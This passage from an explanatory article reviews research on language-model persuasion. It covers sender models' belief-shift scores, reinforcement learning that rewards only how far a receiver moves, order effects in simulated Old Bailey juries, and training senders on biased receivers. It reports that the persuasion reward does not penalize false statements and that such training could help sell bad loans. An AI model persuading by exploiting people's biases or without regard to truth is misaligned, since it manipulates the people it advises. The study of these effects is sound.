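| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.04 | 0.42 |

All of these senders are now well behind the most capable models. Conversation made a much larger difference than the choice of model did in a single message. Cheng and You also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the receiver's movement as the reward. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and it improved against two receivers that were not used in training.

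These gains are hard to interpret as Bayesian persuasion. If a receiver's position moved in proportion to its belief, honest signals could not raise the average position, as with the loan officer's credit limits. Gains of more than a point probably depend on receivers that don't update like Bayesians. The gains also vary greatly with the receiver. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. Because the training reward depends only on the receiver's final position, it doesn't penalize false statements. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 of the conversations, and the reviewers' ratings suggested that the receiver usually changed its mind in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. The ratings make the receiver's responses plausible but don't show that people would have moved as far.

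Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to make simulated receivers more like people. They split trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913 into pieces of evidence. They showed the evidence from each trial to language models in three rounds, with the strongest evidence for conviction either first or last. A Bayesian who had seen all the evidence would reach the same verdict in either order. The language models convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule.

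The researchers then gave the models explicit rules for updating beliefs, including rules that reproduce the common human mistakes of underweighting and overweighting evidence. Large models followed these rules fairly well from instructions alone. Small models didn't, but training them to match the formulas reduced the error in their beliefs by 26.5 percent, measured on more extreme versions of the rules than those in training. In another test, Cheng and colleagues estimated how the court weighed evidence in each of 446 sessions and gave the stronger models those weights. The models matched the real verdicts about 5 to 9 percent better than when they had only played the role of a judge.

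Developers can also train senders on simulated receivers. Small models that practiced on a mix of Bayesian and biased receivers changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models that practiced only on Bayesians, even against GPT-5-mini. They learned to stress causal links, anticipate counterarguments and handle weak evidence more carefully. Such training could help a designer who shares the user's goal make good advice more convincing, but it could also help a vendor who earns a fee on approvals sell bad loans.
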